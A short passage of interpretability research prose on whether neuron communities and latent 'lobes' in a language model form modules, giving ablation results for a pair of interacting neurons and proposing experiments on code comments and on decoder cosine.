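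The "an" community contains a pair of neurons that interact strongly. The average divergence was 0.06 on prompts that the community explained, with the whole community in place and nearly all the other neurons in its six layers removed. Removing any one neuron from the community raised the divergence to at most 0.07, but removing the pair raised it to 0.65. The two neurons can largely replace each other, so removing both has a much larger effect than the separate removals suggest. To show that the community is a module, we would also need to know that pairs of neurons from different communities interact much less on prompts where both communities are active.

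Comments in computer programs would be useful inputs for testing the code lobe, because latents for code and for prose should both be active there. If the lobes are modules, removing the code latents should harm the model's ability to return to valid code after a comment much more than its ability to finish an English sentence within the comment. The damage should also be more specific than the damage from removing random groups of latents with the same size, firing rates and mixture of topics.

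To link such modules to geometry, researchers could then choose pairs of latents that co-fire equally often but differ in decoder cosine, and measure how strongly the two latents in each pair interact. If pairs with higher cosine interact more strongly in the trained network but not in an untrained one, closeness would be evidence about how the trained network computes. If cosine makes no difference, the lobes may reflect only which topics appear together in the text.
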